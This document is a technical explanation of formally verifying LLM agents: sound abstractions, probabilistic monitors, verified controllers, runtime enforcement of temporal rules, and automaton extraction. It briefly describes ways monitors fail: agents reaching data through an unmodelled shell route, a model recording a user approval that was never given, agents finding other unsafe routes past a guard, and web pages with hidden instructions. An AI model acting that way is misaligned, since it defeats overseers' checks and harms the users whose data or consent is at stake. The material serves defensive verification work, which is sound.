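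An engineer can make the proof apply by having a program give the model a fresh description of the state at each turn and no transcript. The description must contain everything the agent needs, and Storm still requires a probability for each outcome of every action. These probabilities are easy to supply for a frozen lake, but nobody has them for the web.

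## Replacing the agent by a small finite model

Storm could check the Frozen Lake agent because it had only 17 states. A customer-service agent has far too many, but most of the text in its context doesn't matter for a rule such as "log in before reading customer data". An engineer can therefore merge configurations that differ only in ways irrelevant to the rule, and verify the much smaller model that remains, called an abstraction of the agent.

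### When an abstraction is sound

A configuration c is the agent's whole state at one moment. An abstraction function α assigns every configuration to one of finitely many abstract states. The engineer then adds moves between the abstract states. The abstraction is sound if every step of the real agent has a counterpart:

if c → c′, then α(c) → α(c′)

The abstract model must also be able to start wherever the agent can start, and an abstract state must count as bad if any configuration in it is bad. By induction, every run of the agent then has a matching abstract run, so if no abstract run reaches a bad state, no run of the agent does.

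Take an agent that may read customer data only while a login is valid, where logins expire after 30 minutes. The program around the language model keeps a flag. It turns the flag on when the login tool reports success, and it refuses to read data while the flag is off. For this agent, α can ignore the text in the context and keep three facts:

| Abstract state | Login valid | Flag | Last step read data |
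|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Off | No |
| B | Yes | On | No |
| C | No | On | No |
| D | Yes | On | Yes |
| E | No | On | Yes |

The language model may request any tool at any time, so the abstraction has a move for every request that the program would carry out. The property is again □(¬auth → ¬access), which only E violates. Starting from A, a model checker finds this counterexample:

A → B → C → E

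The agent logs in, the login expires, and the agent reads the data anyway because nothing turned the flag off. The engineer repairs the program by making it turn the flag off when the login expires. Expiry then leads from B or D back to A, and the agent can no longer reach C or E. The states A, B and D form an inductive invariant, so the repaired program obeys the rule in runs of any length. The proof needs five states and does not require the verifier to run the language model.

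A sound abstraction can still raise false alarms. Without the flag, α would merge A and C. A read is possible from C, so the abstraction would have to allow one from the merged state, and the verifier would report a violation that can't occur in the repaired program. The usual remedy is to test whether the real agent could follow the reported run and, if not, to split the merged state and run the verifier again.

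A move missing from the model is more dangerous than a false alarm, because the verifier doesn't report it. If the agent also has a shell, and the customer data is in an ordinary file, a shell command can read the data without passing the flag check. An abstraction that treats shell commands as harmless omits that step, so a proof about the abstraction doesn't apply to the agent.

### Contexts that the abstraction merges

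An abstraction records which moves the agent can make, but not how often it makes them. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) adds probabilities estimated from recorded runs. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each abstract state records which of several conditions hold, such as whether the stove is on. When the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded moves, so this move gets a probability of 16.85 percent. During a run, the monitor uses the resulting Markov chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

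In tests on household tasks, prompting the agent again at such moments reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent completed 80 percent as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but the agent completed even fewer tasks. The estimates are useful as a warning, but they are not a proof.

An estimated probability is an average over all the contexts in an abstract state. Suppose that 40 of the 184 moves followed a request for dinner, and that the agent turned the stove on in 30 of these and in one of the other 144. The true rates would then be 75 percent and 0.7 percent, and 16.85 percent would describe neither situation. For the merged chain to be exact, all configurations in an abstract state must have the same chance of moving to each abstract state s:

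P(c → s) = P(c′ → s) whenever α(c) = α(c′)

A language model is not guaranteed to satisfy this condition. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests a related one on models trained to continue games of Othello. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position allow the same continuations, so a model that tracked the position would treat both sequences alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98 on this test, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

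The difference matters most when someone else can influence the context. An ordinary customer question and a web page with hidden instructions to export the database can both leave the login agent in state A. If the agent never tried to read data while in A during a thousand ordinary runs, those runs are weak evidence of what it will do after reading the page. More runs of the same kind make the average more precise but don't add contexts like that page.

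A move that never occurred in the records would otherwise get probability zero, so ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every move that the engineers consider possible. With four possible moves and a constant of 1, a move that never occurred in 184 observations gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5 percent, which comes from the constant and not from the agent's recorded behavior.

A sound version would give each move a range of probabilities that holds for every context in the abstract state. Finding this range requires bounding the language model's output over all those contexts, which no current verifier can do for a large transformer.

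### Trace languages and memory

An agent's memory determines whether a finite abstraction can capture its control flow exactly. In *Are Agents Just Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) sort agents into three classes by the memory the surrounding program gives them. Each class corresponds to a type of formal language, where a language is a set of possible traces.

| Memory | Type of trace language | Example of a rule that the traces can follow |
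|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Regular | A login comes before the first read |
| A stack | Context-free | Subtasks finish in the reverse of the order in which they began, at any depth |
| Unlimited, with free reading and writing | Recursively enumerable | The trace records a run of a given program that halts |

Finite automata recognise the regular languages and pushdown automata recognise the context-free ones, so reachability is decidable for agents in these two classes. If a language is recursively enumerable, a program can confirm every trace that belongs to it, but may run forever on one that doesn't.

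The theorems in the first version of the paper are weaker than they look. That version defined a "regular agent" as a finite set of states with a start state, inputs, a transition function and final states. This is the definition of a finite automaton, so the equivalence proof only has to rename the parts. It is harder to determine which real agents fit the definitions. The first version put ReAct in the class with unlimited memory, whereas Viriyasuthee treats it as a pushdown automaton. The first version also put agents built as graphs in the LangGraph framework in the unlimited-memory class if their graphs have cycles. But finite automata can have cycles too, so only the memory updates could justify this classification.

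The revised version, retitled *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, is more careful. The first version treated the agent as deterministic and defined its language as the set of input sequences that bring it to a final state. The revision instead assigns probabilities to traces of the agent's interaction with its tools. Its theorems concern the support, the set of traces with a probability above zero. They hold only if the program enforces the memory limit and no information from outside that memory can affect the agent's decisions. It also adds an abstraction map and a case study that designs a booking controller at each of the three levels.

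Koohestani and colleagues call an abstraction exact for control if it preserves which moves are possible. Their definition doesn't require the merged configurations to have equal probabilities, so an abstraction can meet it and still give the wrong probability of a violation.

Under plain sampling, every token has a positive probability, so the support contains every trace that the program and its tools permit. Replacing one language model with another wouldn't change the support, so the trace language is a property of the program and carries no information about what a particular model tends to do.

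The classification also leaves out the power of external tools, so the proofs for regular agents don't automatically cover an agent that can store text in files.

### Verified controllers

In the login example, the verifier assumes that the language model may pick any option the program offers. Koohestani and colleagues describe a design that suits this assumption. The program defines a fixed graph of states, and the model only selects one of the existing edges. It can't add a state or store anything that outlasts the step. Standard model checking then covers every choice the model could make.

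*Agentproof* (2026) automates much of this work. The tool converts workflows written in four common agent frameworks into graphs. It checks for structural faults, such as a node that leads nowhere, and compiles temporal rules into finite automata. An engineer can use it to check whether a workflow can reach a destructive tool, or whether a human review always comes between two sensitive actions. Checking takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

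In tests on 18 curated workflows, dead ends and missing human approvals were common. This shows that the tool can find such faults, but a hand-picked set of this size can't show how often they occur in deployed agents. The result also depends on the accuracy of the extracted graph. If a tool's own code can call another tool and the graph omits that call, the abstraction is unsound.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) questions the value of structural checks, since advanced models seldom make structural mistakes and a valid workflow may still do the wrong thing. This objection is weaker for safety rules, because a missing approval step is a fault in the program, however capable the model is.

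For agents without a fixed workflow, a verifier can check the plan for a single task. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, which translates an agent's plan into a finite transition system and checks it against temporal rules before the agent acts. The proof covers only that plan, and it holds only if the program keeps the agent to the plan.

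The evidence for tools of this kind is still thin. Dantas and colleagues rated 12 of their 38 studies at high risk of bias, typically because the studies tested in a single domain, claimed effectiveness without giving numbers, or relied on a language model as the judge. A model checker that receives only recorded traces can find violations only in those traces, which is a form of testing. To prove a controller safe, it needs the controller's whole graph.

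### Enforcing temporal rules during a run

A program can also leave the order of actions to the model and check each tool call before carrying it out. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, do this with a system called Agent-C. An engineer writes rules in a small language with predicates such as Before and After. For example, before the agent looks up an order, it must have called the tool that identifies the user, and that tool must have returned the order's owner. In first-order logic, a rule of this form says

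∀t (call at t is "look up order" → ∃t′ < t (call at t′ is "identify user", and its result is the order's owner))

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses a solver to check whether any continuation of this record could satisfy all the rules. If so, Agent-C carries out the call. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models it can resume from the start of the faulty call, but with commercial models it has to send the whole prompt again.

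Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfied the rules before a call, it still satisfies them afterwards. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights or on the length of the run. But it assumes that no other process changes the tools' data between the check and the call, and that the functions that read this data are correct.

The guarantee is weaker for obligations about the future. For example, a rule might require the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C can't make the model request the closing call, so a run may end with the obligation unmet, and the program then marks the run as an error. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without this error. This kind of enforcement therefore suits safety properties much better than properties that require something to happen eventually.

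The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. They also included 17 tasks per domain in which the user tries to make the agent break a rule. The table shows the retail results. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model | Rules kept, ordinary tasks | Tasks completed | Rules kept, hostile tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
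| Qwen3-32B alone | 38% | 26% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93% | 77% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The theorem predicts the figure of 100 percent, so that result mainly confirms that the software works. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because it shows that the checks didn't stop the agents from doing their work. Some of the rise follows from the definition, since preventing a violation can turn a failed task into a successful one. With Qwen3-32B, the average time per ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

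In the Agent-C tests, the model's judgement can affect the verified part. Some rules require the user's approval before a change, so the experimenters gave the agent an extra tool that only adds an approval to the record. If the model calls this tool when the user has not agreed, the solver finds the approval in the record and allows the change. Agent-C guarantees that an approval call came before the change, but whether the user approved depends on the model.

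*MENTOR* (2026) has a similar dependence. It enforces rules about the order of calls and the values of their arguments, and steers the agent towards calls that make progress. Because the task and some tool results are in ordinary language, a second language model has to label them before the program can apply the rules. A wrong label can make the program enforce the wrong rule.

Blocking actions can also keep an agent from doing its job. In a τ-bench study by Dantas and colleagues, a guard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's results are much better, probably in part because it helps the model find a permitted alternative. But the two studies used different guards and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

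All of these systems also need correct rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the English retail policy into Agent-C rules that gave the same results as handwritten ones. Dantas and colleagues report that only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations had the right meaning on a harder benchmark for a planning language.

### Extracting an automaton from a network

So far, the engineer has designed the finite model and left the language model's choices open. If one could extract a small automaton from the trained network itself, a proof could cover those choices too.

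*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) extracts a finite automaton from a recurrent network using L*, a classic algorithm for learning automata from queries. L* first queries whether the network accepts particular strings. Suppose the network accepts only strings made of ones. Then 1 and 11 belong to the same state because the network treats them alike whatever follows them, while 10 needs another state because the network rejects it. Once the answers determine an automaton, L* constructs it and queries whether it is equivalent to the network. If not, L* uses a counterexample to improve the automaton.

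Running the network answers the questions about single strings, but it can't settle the equivalence question, which covers infinitely many strings. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) calls the equivalence question the greatest challenge in using L*. The 2017 method builds a second automaton by dividing the network's hidden vectors into regions and treating each region as a state, then compares it with the proposed one. If the two disagree, either the proposed automaton is wrong or a region is too coarse. Agreement doesn't prove that the proposed automaton matches the network, because the method determines each region's transitions from a single sample vector.

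A transformer has no hidden state that it updates from token to token. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracts the automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider the extra network unnecessary. They use the vector that the transformer computes just before its output as the state.

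Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on simple languages of zeros and ones, using strings of 32 symbols. For the language of strings containing only ones, the method recovered the correct automaton from all three transformers they trained, in about a tenth of a second each. The method failed on parity. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and the extracted automata agreed with them only half the time on the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings. Adriaensen and Maene explain that the extraction breaks down when a transformer hasn't learned a rule that holds at every length. Unfortunately, networks with irregular behaviour are the ones that most need verification. Also, for some transformers, any equivalent automaton is too large to write down.

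Researchers have also built automata from the recorded actions of whole agents. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel (2026) learned finite models of a penetration-testing agent's strategies in a case study with 12 vulnerable machines. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve public datasets and got automata with only 7 to 43 states. Their method merges all points in the traces that follow the same kind of action, so each automaton has one state per kind of action plus a starting state. These automata predict failures fairly well, but they are too coarse for the login rule. Suppose half the runs are "log in, search, read" and the other half are "search, log in, read". The automaton then allows a search at the start and a read after a search. It therefore accepts the run "search, read", which breaks the rule and is not in the traces.

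The machine can also lack moves that the agent really makes. Cho and colleagues delete most moves that occur only once in the records, which helps with prediction but may remove a rare violation. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method has seen all r moves after

N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p

independent runs, if each move occurs in a run with probability at least p. For a coding agent with 51 moves, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 693 runs. For a move that occurs in one run in a million, it is about 7 million.

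In one experiment by Cho and colleagues, a single machine built from the traces of four language models fitted all four perfectly. They conclude that, within these tasks, the surrounding program shapes the order of actions more than the language model does. This makes small models of the program look reasonable, but it also means that such a machine reveals little about how the language models differ.

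### Proofs about the program and proofs about the model

The main advantage of a verified controller is that verifying it takes little computation. The amount depends on the number of abstract states and rules, neither of which grows with the size of the language model or the length of the run. The login proof also leaves the model's choices open, so it still holds if the engineer installs a new model, a web page contains malicious instructions, or someone has hidden a backdoor in the weights. An agent can delete a file or send a payment only through a tool, so the program can check every such action.

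These proofs establish facts about the surrounding program, not about the model's choices. For rules about permissions and the order of calls, this makes the guarantee stronger, because it holds for every model rather than just one. The limitation matters much more for properties that depend on the model choosing well. A program that refuses every request would pass the login agent's safety check, and with an unconstrained chooser the login agent itself can stay in A forever, so no proof can show that it ever helps the customer.

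The objection is also strong where harm comes from the content of a permitted action. Once a customer has logged in, the rules allow the agent to answer questions, and the five-state model does not distinguish a correct refund amount from an invented one. A coding agent allowed to edit a file can put a security hole in it. An engineer can add checks for particular kinds of content, but each check needs a definition that a program can apply without relying on another language model.

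A fact about the model could strengthen the proof if it held for every context in an abstract state. For example, if a verifier could show that the model never requests a payment in any context in A, the engineer could delete that move from the abstraction. Recorded runs aren't enough evidence to delete it, because the abstraction would then be unsound for any context the runs missed.
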